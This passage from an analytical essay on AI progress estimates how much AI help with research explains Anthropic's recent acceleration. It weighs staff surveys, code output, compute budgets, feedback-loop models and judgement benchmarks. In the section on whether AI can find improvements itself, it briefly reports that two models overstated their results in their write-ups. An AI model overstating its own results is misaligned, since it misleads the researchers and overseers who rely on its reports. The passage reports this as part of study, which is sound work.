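| 1.72 | 0.59 | 0.55 | Rises as much as uplift | 2.8 | 2.8 |

*The 0.59 comes from the 2024 estimates of compute and algorithmic progress, and the 0.55 from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.*

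The required uplift depends little on the weight of labour but heavily on experiment compute. If Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute than the old trend implies, an uplift of about three could explain what METR found. The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters even more. With the assumptions in the fourth row, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires an uplift of only 2.3, while a speed-up of 3 requires 18.

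The equations also assume that labour can make up for scarce compute fairly well. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort, so AI could not have made algorithms improve 2.8 times as fast unless experiment compute had also risen. METR's finding is therefore evidence that either compute is not a severe bottleneck or Anthropic found more compute.

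Cotra's last step accounts for easy ideas running out sooner. In the third row of the table, β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, is 0.5. Labour's exponent is also 0.5, so the required uplift rises in proportion to how far software is ahead of its old trend. On that trend, software became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. At the faster pace, its efficiency would be 1.35 times the trend level after two months, 1.8 times after four and about six times after a year.

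The required uplift therefore starts at 7.6 and rises to 10 after two months, 14 after four months and 46 after a year. Cotra's figure fits AI having driven the acceleration for only a couple of months. On these assumptions, AI is unlikely to have driven the whole acceleration since October 2025, because an uplift of 46 would be far above even the informal reports of Anthropic's staff. This supports METR's view that something else contributed at first. The gap could also mean that ideas are running out more slowly, or that experiment compute has grown faster.

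### What Anthropic's code output implies

Another way to estimate uplift is to start with what researchers produce. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

METR's Thomas Kwa used the figure to estimate uplift, and stresses that some of his colleagues disagree with the result. He supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If coding and other work combine in the same way as labour and compute above, then:

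uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The overall uplift hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers move their time to other tasks as coding gets faster. They would spend only 17% of their time coding, so AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code, and the overall uplift would be 2.75. If code is a good substitute (an elasticity of 2), they would spend 83% of their time coding, so a 4.8-fold speed-up would be enough, and the uplift would be 2.9.

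The value of the extra code matters more. AI may speed up unimportant code much more than important code, which lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs. In METR's 2025 study of software developers, those with access to AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.8 lowers the estimated uplift to about two. Some code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include an interface for viewing long AI runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

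Kwa's figure is for the spring and leaves out AI's help with other work, so it could be consistent with a tenfold uplift in October. But an uplift that large is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's code output per person, which was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. If it had doubled again to 16 times by October, a tenfold uplift would still require AI to multiply researchers' output on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, by about six. An uplift of three to four, with more compute for experiments, fits the code figures more easily.

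### Why staff reports are unreliable

The best support for a tenfold uplift is that Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold one. But people are poor judges of their own uplift. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source developers to use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion, their true uplift would be a little over eightfold. Their error may differ, though, and Kwa thinks the developers' error came partly from inexperience with AI tools.

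Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original study now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero.

METR considers these figures too low, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them kept some tasks out of the study for this reason. One left out tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI, so the study missed some tenfold speedups. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't measure their time reliably.

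Surveys are therefore becoming more necessary as experiments become harder to run, but they have been weak. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In March 2026 the median respondent to a survey at Anthropic reported an uplift of four. The rise from four to twelve in about seven months is probably better evidence that uplift has increased than either number is of how large the uplift is.

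### Research activity at OpenAI

OpenAI's measures also show that researchers now work very differently, running more experiments and asking colleagues for less help. Attendance fell at the office hours some teams held to help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical-support channel also declined, apparently because researchers were asking AI agents instead.

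These changes mostly concern the execution of research. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the work that AI does least well will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

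In November OpenAI added measures of the results, including lines of code changed and its own version of ECI. The ECI measure is more useful for judging acceleration, because a lab can produce much more code and run many more experiments without making the next model much better.

### Whether AI can find the improvements itself

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested a harder part of research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

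This is strong evidence that the tested models could not replace the researchers who invent new methods. It is weaker evidence against uplift, because a person can supply the idea and leave the coding and testing to AI. Anthropic's staff told METR about a similar division of work. They said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though they saw "signs of life" that it might soon do so (Chan and Huamani).

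The result does make a tenfold uplift harder to believe. Suppose that finding good ideas used to take 20% of researchers' time, that AI doesn't help with it, and that other work can't substitute for it. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the uplift could be at most fivefold. A tenfold uplift would require AI to have sped up at least 90% of the old workload. If the other 10% still took as long as before, AI would have to have made the rest nearly instant.

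### More compute for experiments

METR's confidence is about training compute, so experiment compute remains a possible explanation. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If compute rises in proportion to uplift, labour accounts for 55% of the extra algorithmic progress in Greenblatt's model and compute for 45%. AI's share of the whole acceleration then falls from 80% to about 44%.

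The two percentages may measure different things. If Anthropic moved chips to research because AI had made researchers more productive, AI could be the ultimate cause of most of the acceleration even though compute directly accounted for nearly half of it. The distinction matters for future progress because Anthropic can't keep increasing the share of its chips that it uses for experiments, while AI can keep improving.

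The full adjustment that Tadepalli describes would have been hard to make within a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's bill for chips and other infrastructure came to just under $10 billion. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Steady fourfold growth was already part of the old trend, so it can't explain a faster pace by itself. If total compute stayed on that trend, raising experiment compute to 2.8 times its own trend would mean raising its share of the total from, say, 20% to 56%.

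Doubling the share from 20% to 40% is easier to believe, since Anthropic also had to train models and serve a growing number of customers. That would lower the required uplift to 3.6. Extra compute is probably the best reason to think Cotra's figure is too high, but it is unlikely to explain METR's result without a substantial uplift.

### A new training method

AI progress had already sped up before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve on four measures of ability. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, tested its predictions on later models, then added another data point and repeated the process. They found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. The best description was a separate straight line for "reasoning" models. These models work through a problem before answering, and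 developers train them with much more reinforcement learning. They started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

On ECI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six for other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at those problems and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data.

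In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration is a delayed version of the 2024 speed-up. That speed-up was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. If coding agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, it is odd that it looks so much like OpenAI's, which they could not have caused.

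This explanation fits the timing well, and METR also thinks that other factors contributed in late 2025. But the rates of progress count against it. If the 29 points a year on METR's chart is the recent rate, dividing it by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15. That is already close to the 14 points a year of the leading reasoning models and far above the six of the other models. This suggests that Anthropic was not catching up with a speed-up it had missed, though a point on AECI may not represent the same amount of progress as a point on ECI.

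A new training method could also produce a temporary burst of progress. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the growth of time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's compute, the company can increase it 50-fold using the chips it already has, but can then at most double it again without more. METR still found tenfold annual growth in November 2026, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the prediction also covers 2027.

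### Larger models

Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier ones, and a larger model can score higher without any change in the pace of research. A single jump when Mythos arrived reasonably describes the data from the public models alone. But the unreleased models kept improving faster than the old trend after that jump, which rules out a single jump as a description of all the data (Mowshowitz).

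dprkay's fit, a step followed by a trend 1.63 times as fast, remains possible and would still be a large acceleration. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration and experiment compute stayed on trend, the uplift needed falls to about four. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between when Anthropic first has a model and when that model's help shows up in its successors. Mythos was in use inside Anthropic by the first quarter of 2026, so its help can't explain a change that began in October 2025.

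The timing suggests that training methods and larger models started the acceleration and that AI's help has kept it going. METR's judgement allows for this, because its 80% refers to the current acceleration, not to the whole year.

### Tuning to benchmarks

Developers can also raise benchmark scores by training on similar tasks. This is especially easy in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up. METR acknowledges that its own result has the same limit. Such training would exaggerate the acceleration only if Anthropic did more of it after October 2025 than before. If rivals had always done more of it than Anthropic, as METR suggests, Anthropic's scores would reflect real ability better than theirs.

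Tuned abilities can still contribute to the feedback loop, because much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. Training on such tasks can speed up research even if it doesn't improve judgement. So tuning is a better objection to claims about AI's general ability than to METR's claim that AI is helping Anthropic improve its models.

### Telling a lasting break from a temporary jump

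Further AECI scores would help to separate these explanations. The old trend was about 15 points a year and the recent one about 29.

| Cause of the recent pace | Expected AECI gain over the next year | Another sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off step to larger models | About 15 points | Models of the same size improve at the old pace |
| A new training method | Near 29 at first, then less | Progress slows as reinforcement learning stops growing faster than total compute |
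| More compute for experiments | Falls back towards 15 | Progress slows when the share of chips used for experiments stops rising |
| AI's help, with uplift growing just enough to offset harder ideas | About 29 | Uplift rises but the pace stays the same |
| AI's help, with uplift growing faster than that | More than 29 | The pace itself keeps rising |

After six months, the old and new trends would differ by about seven points. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual reasoning models are mostly three to five points wide, so scores from several models released over that period should show which trend fits better. However, Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, and at the recent pace scores would rise by more than three points in that time. A forecaster would have to allow for the delay before treating lower scores in 2027 as a return to the old trend.

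Scores alone aren't enough to distinguish AI's help from other lasting causes of faster progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate compute, and gives Anthropic's current figures. If AECI rose by 29 points or more in a year while the share of compute used for experiments stayed flat and Anthropic introduced no larger class of model or major new training method, AI's help would be by far the most likely explanation.

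OpenAI provides another test of why Anthropic's progress accelerated. OpenAI's progress already sped up in 2024 because of reasoning models, and its researchers now use AI agents heavily. If AI's help with research caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's own version of ECI should show a second speed-up in 2026. If Anthropic was only adopting a training method that OpenAI already had, OpenAI's scores should stay on the trend they have followed since 2024.

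## How well feedback-loop models can be fitted to past data

Modellers must give every quantity in a feedback-loop model a value before the model can forecast anything, a step economists call calibration. They take some values from records of past progress and others from surveys of AI companies' staff, and they guess the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues needed all three to estimate that AI research was not yet accelerating under its own power. Their threshold, a 15% gain in research productivity for each ECI point, depends on two numbers. One is *r*, the returns to research. They take software efficiency and research input to have each roughly tripled every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. The other comes from plotting models' ECI scores against training compute. Scores rise by about 4.5 points when compute doubles, or 6.5 points when it grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms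 help as much as an equal increase in compute. The threshold is then:

1 / (*r* × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no data on how much each extra point in a model's score speeds up engineers, so they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody could show that AI made engineers faster at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their uplift.

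The result is just as sensitive to *r*. If *r* were 1.8, the same survey would put AI past the threshold.

### One history, several values of r

When software improves at a steady rate, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, its growth rate is the natural logarithm of that factor, so tripling gives ln 3, or about 1.10. It is hard to decide what counts as research input. Suppose that each year software efficiency triples, the number of research staff grows 1.5-fold, and compute for experiments grows fourfold.

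| What counts as research input | Growth per year | *r* | Return once AI does the research on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1.5-fold | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Staff and compute, about equally | 2.5-fold | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Compute | 4-fold | 0.8 | 0 |

*Invented figures. The last column assumes that better software does not make useful experiments any cheaper.*

The last column matters most for a software intelligence explosion. Automation multiplies labour but not chips, so only labour's share of the return counts. The same past data are then consistent with a loop that accelerates strongly, one that slows down, or no loop at all. If better software does reduce the compute that experiments need, the return is *r*, but its values still fall on both sides of 1.

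The real record separates the inputs even less well. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the total staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. When two inputs grow at nearly the same rate, the estimate of *r* is much the same whichever one the modeller uses, but the record then gives almost no information about how much each input contributed. A forecast that assumes a fixed stock of chips depends on those contributions.

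The rate of software progress is also hard to estimate. One estimate is threefold a year for pretraining, and two others are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research input grows 2.5-fold a year, these estimates give *r* values of 1.2, 1.4 and 2.5, respectively.

Part of the disagreement comes from the way researchers measure algorithms, which is to credit them with whatever progress compute can't explain. Cunningham and colleagues show how badly this can mislead with an extreme case:

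ability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If both start equal and grow tenfold, ability grows a hundredfold. An analyst would attribute a tenfold gain to compute and another tenfold gain to algorithms. But if compute had stayed fixed, the better algorithms would have added nothing. Real algorithms depend less on compute than this, but one study found that they had improved pretraining 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. To the extent that algorithmic gains need more compute to work, an *r* estimated from past data is too high for a future in which the chips stay fixed.

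The formula also requires steady growth, which may already have ended. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out of their estimate of research input because they thought the share of spending was probably still small, and because their figure for software progress dated from 2024.

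### What companies' budgets reveal

A company's budget can be used to estimate how much each input matters. If the company spends its research money well, the last dollar spent on staff adds as much as the last dollar spent on chips, and each input's share of spending equals its weight in producing research. A 2024 estimate put researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of training leading models. With a third of the weight on staff and the rest on compute, research input in the invented history grows 2.9-fold a year and *r* is almost exactly 1.

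This shows only what managers believe about their inputs, and they could be wrong. Outsiders also have no figures for what companies spend on running AI for research, the part of the budget that automation increases.

Even so, the method gives a useful check on the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the productivity gain from one ECI point should equal the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3. That number reflects how many extra copies of a weaker model would match a model one point better. For the gain to reach 15%, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI. Probably no company was close to this in 2024. It is harder to rule out for late 2026, when the heaviest users at OpenAI were each using thousands of dollars of AI a day.

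### Published estimates of r

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli gathers the main estimates of *r*. Two come from Forethought. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared doubling times in several fields, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden later based their estimate on computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues based theirs on chess programs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, made separate estimates for vision and language.

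| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running models at a fixed level of ability | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

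Most of the central values are above 1, which is some evidence for acceleration. But four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1, and people did the research in all of these fields.

A small change to the model is enough to change Tadepalli's answer. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold, so the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. The model leaves out compute for experiments. Including a chip stock that grows 3.3-fold a year, with the same weight as staff, would raise the denominator to 1.03 and lower the result to 0.9.

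Tadepalli also estimates whether AI is learning new research tasks fast enough to keep the remaining human work from holding up the loop. The lengths of 96 METR tasks with timed human attempts suggest that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needed people. Earlier research attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software, and only that part would continue if the supply of chips were fixed. Combining these figures with staff growth gives a return of 3.45, well above the required 1.

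The 60% figure is the doubtful step. METR's designers chose which tasks to include, so the mix of task lengths may be very different from how AI researchers divide their hours between short and long tasks.

When Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurs in 49% of runs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, because the ranges only reflect the spread in the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the runs in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

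### How far labour can replace compute

Economists usually estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, from prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy more of it per researcher, and it will buy a lot more if compute can easily do the work of people:

compute per researcher = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

If the price of compute relative to wages halves and compute per researcher quadruples, σ is 2, and labour and compute are good substitutes. But experiments may be useful only at some fixed fraction of the size of the largest models, and those models may also have grown fourfold. A useful experiment then takes four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much relative to wages. The number of useful experiments per researcher hasn't changed, so on this reading σ is zero.

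Whitfill and Cheryl Wu applied the price method to AI companies, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Estimates in this literature range from inputs being needed in fixed proportions to inputs being good substitutes for each other.

Modellers choose a value for σ themselves when they lack the data to estimate it. The AI Futures Model's median value is equivalent to a σ of about 0.87. Thomas Kwa reports asking Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, why the group hadn't simply used 1. Lifland replied, roughly, that with a σ of 1, infinite compute would produce infinite progress with a fixed number of researchers, which seemed implausible. Kwa finds this less implausible than Lifland does and uses 1 in a rival model.

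Whether the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 1 or 0.87 makes little difference over modest changes in labour, but a large difference over big ones. If the two inputs start out equally important and compute stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold at a σ of 1 and about sevenfold at 0.87. A millionfold increase raises it a thousandfold at 1 but only 46-fold at 0.87. At 0.87, effort can never rise more than about a hundredfold, however much labour is added. The two values would therefore be hard to tell apart using data from a period of modest changes, even though they imply very different explosions.

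Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle the matter by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, though less so if they varied AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Six models compared

The main models differ in what they include and in which of their numbers are supported by evidence. They also estimate different quantities, so their results are not rival estimates.

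| Model | What it represents | Source of the key numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric model | AI takes over research and other work as effective compute grows | Trends in compute and spending; a guess at the compute needed for full automation | Median of about three years from 20% to full automation |
| Epoch AI's GATE | Similar, with investment that responds to the wider economy | Similar, plus substitution estimates from the whole economy | Human-level AI by 2034 on its central settings |
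| Forethought's model | Fully automated software research on fixed chips | Past efficiency gains; a guess at the limits of software | *r* of 1.2, but anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 |
| AI Futures Model | AI automates coding, then research judgement | Time horizons, surveys and revenue; guesses about judgement | Median for automated coding between November 2027 and January 2030 |
| METR's simpler model | AI does a growing share of research tasks | Mostly educated guesses | 99% automation of AI research in 2032 |
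| Cunningham and colleagues | Each gain in ability raises research productivity | Growth rates and a staff survey | A 9% gain per ECI point, against a threshold of 15% |

*The AI Futures Model's dates are its three builders' overall forecasts in August 2026, which include their own adjustments.*

Some of the models' parameter values were estimated in a different setting from the one they are used in. GATE's central value for how easily one task can substitute for another is 0.61. Such values come from estimates of how capital replaces labour across the whole economy, and Tadepalli reuses this one for the tasks within AI research. It may be a reasonable approximation, but nobody has checked it against data from a research laboratory.

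Kwa's model is the easiest to take apart. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its central equation is:

growth rate of software = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(−β)

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute, *S* is software efficiency and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when *f* is 0.75, each of those tasks gets four times as many people. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. As effective compute grows, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 but never reaches it.

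Kwa calls the values "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. Kwa's range for *f* in January 2026 is 0.25 to 0.5, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.3 to 2. Raising *f* from 0.5 to 0.73 is assumed to take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. Kwa gives labour 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labour and compute, whereas Cotra gives it half and Ryan Greenblatt's model gives it 55%. One would expect this disagreement if past data can't be used to separate the effects of labour and compute.

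The weight given to labour has little effect on Kwa's forecast date for automated AI research, because labour and compute both keep growing quickly in the model. The difficulty of separating their effects is a much more serious problem for forecasting takeoff, when one might surge while the other stays flat. Kwa therefore presents the model as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, not of what happens afterwards. The model deliberately leaves out superhuman judgement and any acceleration in time horizons. Software growth never accelerates into an explosion, but in most runs AI still becomes at least a thousand times more efficient by 2035.

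A modeller would normally test such a model by starting it in the past and comparing its output with what happened. Kwa thinks this is probably impossible here because the model is about the effect of automation, and there was hardly any before 2025.

### From a survey to a date

The AI Futures Model started from a guess about how long a task AI would have to complete (its "time horizon") before it could replace a company's programmers. The estimate of the effective compute needed to reach that horizon depended on whether horizons would grow superexponentially, which could move the projected date of replacement by two decades.

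Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other starting points, revenue and coding uplift. They prefer uplift and explain it with a simple model in which the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace all of a company's programmers. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

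Surveys of Anthropic's staff showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the last survey followed an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who had the impression that progress was slower.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated coding |
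|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

*The 1.04 is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's experiment with developers. The 4 is the survey figure.*

All three starting points gave similar dates in the full model, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But this agreement doesn't test the rest of the model, because every run uses the same equations after the starting point has set the compute needed for automated coding. Those equations strongly affect the forecast. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* in late 2025, its forecast date for fully automated coding moved three to five years later, mostly because the new model treated the automation of research differently, not because of new evidence.

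### Measuring research judgement

Once AI has automated coding, progress in the AI Futures Model depends mainly on research judgement (often called "taste"), which means choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. If judgement improves fast enough, the model can produce an intelligence explosion without more chips or better coding. Until recently, the model's builders had little but intuition for estimating how fast judgement improves.

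*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI research judgement separately from programming, using eight research problems such as choosing training data. The AI being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran them. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each problem with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt became the standard.

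The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a result and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The score therefore expresses better judgement as extra compute for experiments, a form that feedback-loop models can use.

The multiplier was 0.03 for GPT-4 and 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) for Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models. It doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). A Chow test that allows for an unknown break date strongly supports this change in trend.

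A second measure from the same attempts, the quality of the final result regardless of how soon a model reached it, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break. Before December 2025 both measures doubled about every 14 months, so a fixed relationship between them can't explain both periods, even though a large saving in compute can go with a small gain in quality if quality rises slowly with compute. Recent models have become much quicker at reaching good results, but the quality of their best results hasn't accelerated to match. The saving in compute is still valuable to a feedback loop that is short of chips.

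Jaffe and Sherburn also found that none of 540 final submissions from models contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the problems may not have required one. Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

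The problems were easier than real research in at least one important way, because models could check their scores as they went. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal also doesn't test the ability to choose problems. But an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert, so a developer could afford many more attempts by the model.

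When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, the chance that better judgement alone would set off an intelligence explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that judgement improves as much per ECI point in a leading company's research as it does on small problems that can be scored quickly.

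Since the break, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, or risen by about 16% a point. That is close to the 15% threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the multiplier applies only to compute for experiments. If experiments account for half of research effort, better judgement adds about 8% a point, and AI's help with coding and other work would have to supply the rest of the 15%. The estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling.

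### Refitting the model to Anthropic's acceleration

The modellers had lacked an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up progress at a leading company until METR's assessment of Anthropic provided one in November. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had raised the pace to 1.7 times what it had been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November 2026.

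They responded by conditioning the model on the new figure. They ran it many times with the same equations and parameter ranges, and kept only the runs that matched the acceleration. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would be kept. The parameters of the kept runs show which settings are compatible with the new evidence, and the later years of those runs form the new forecast.

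The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs is February 2027. Extrapolating AI's research judgement at its recent pace, with no further speed-up, gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the extrapolation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The full model's date is only five to seven months earlier, and not all of the difference comes from feedback, because the surviving runs usually start from a higher level of judgement, with AI already equal to a median human researcher in September 2026. The runs also include the further automation that the extrapolation leaves out.

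The forecast also depends on how AI's contribution reached 1.7 in November. When Lifland and colleagues also required the contribution to have been 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because most runs that had matched only the November figure were accelerating faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 implies.

Conditioning can correct a model's parameters but not its equations. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the model's structure was sound. If it was, the speed-up had a 4% chance of happening. If the model had some unknown fault, the chance was perhaps 30%. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should put the chance of a fault at about 45%. If the model does have a fault, the runs that survive conditioning may match November for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to February. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model missed, including possible faults in its structure, but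 reached no strong conclusions.

The target of 1.7 for AI's direct contribution may be too high. Tadepalli argues that extra compute for experiments was a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and estimates that AI labour accounts for about 44% of that acceleration. On this estimate, AI's direct contribution would be about 1.4. Fewer of the original runs would then be ruled out, and the median of the remaining runs would probably be later.

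Independent measurements of judgement provide a partial check on the surviving runs. The best AI model on TasteVal used experiments more efficiently than the best of a few experts, which is consistent with AI having reached the level of a median researcher. Epoch AI's October test is much less consistent with that level, since GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the gain from a method that people had invented. A feedback-loop model that gives judgement a single score can't represent both results, and the February date depends on the assumption that AI will improve as quickly at the part of judgement it does badly as at the part it does well.

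## How forecasts of each kind have fared

It is too early to check the February 2027 date, but enough time has passed to compare older forecasts of both kinds with events. Most of them are about when human-level AI will arrive. The comparison is rough because the forecasters defined human-level AI differently.

| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computing power compared with the brain's | Human-level AI in 2010 | At least 16 years too early |
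| Moravec, 1999 | The same | 2040 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, about 2000 | The same | Late 2020s | Open, and close to many current forecasts |
| Cotra, 2020 | Compute needed to train a system like the brain | Median of 2050 | Open, but probably late |
| Davidson, 2023 | Feedback-loop model | 2040 | Newer inputs give the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted trend | Time horizons double every 207 days | Too slow |
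| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Scenario supported by simulations | From automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 | Most measures somewhat behind |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Fitted trend, adjusted upwards | A 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | Too low |

### Computing power and the brain

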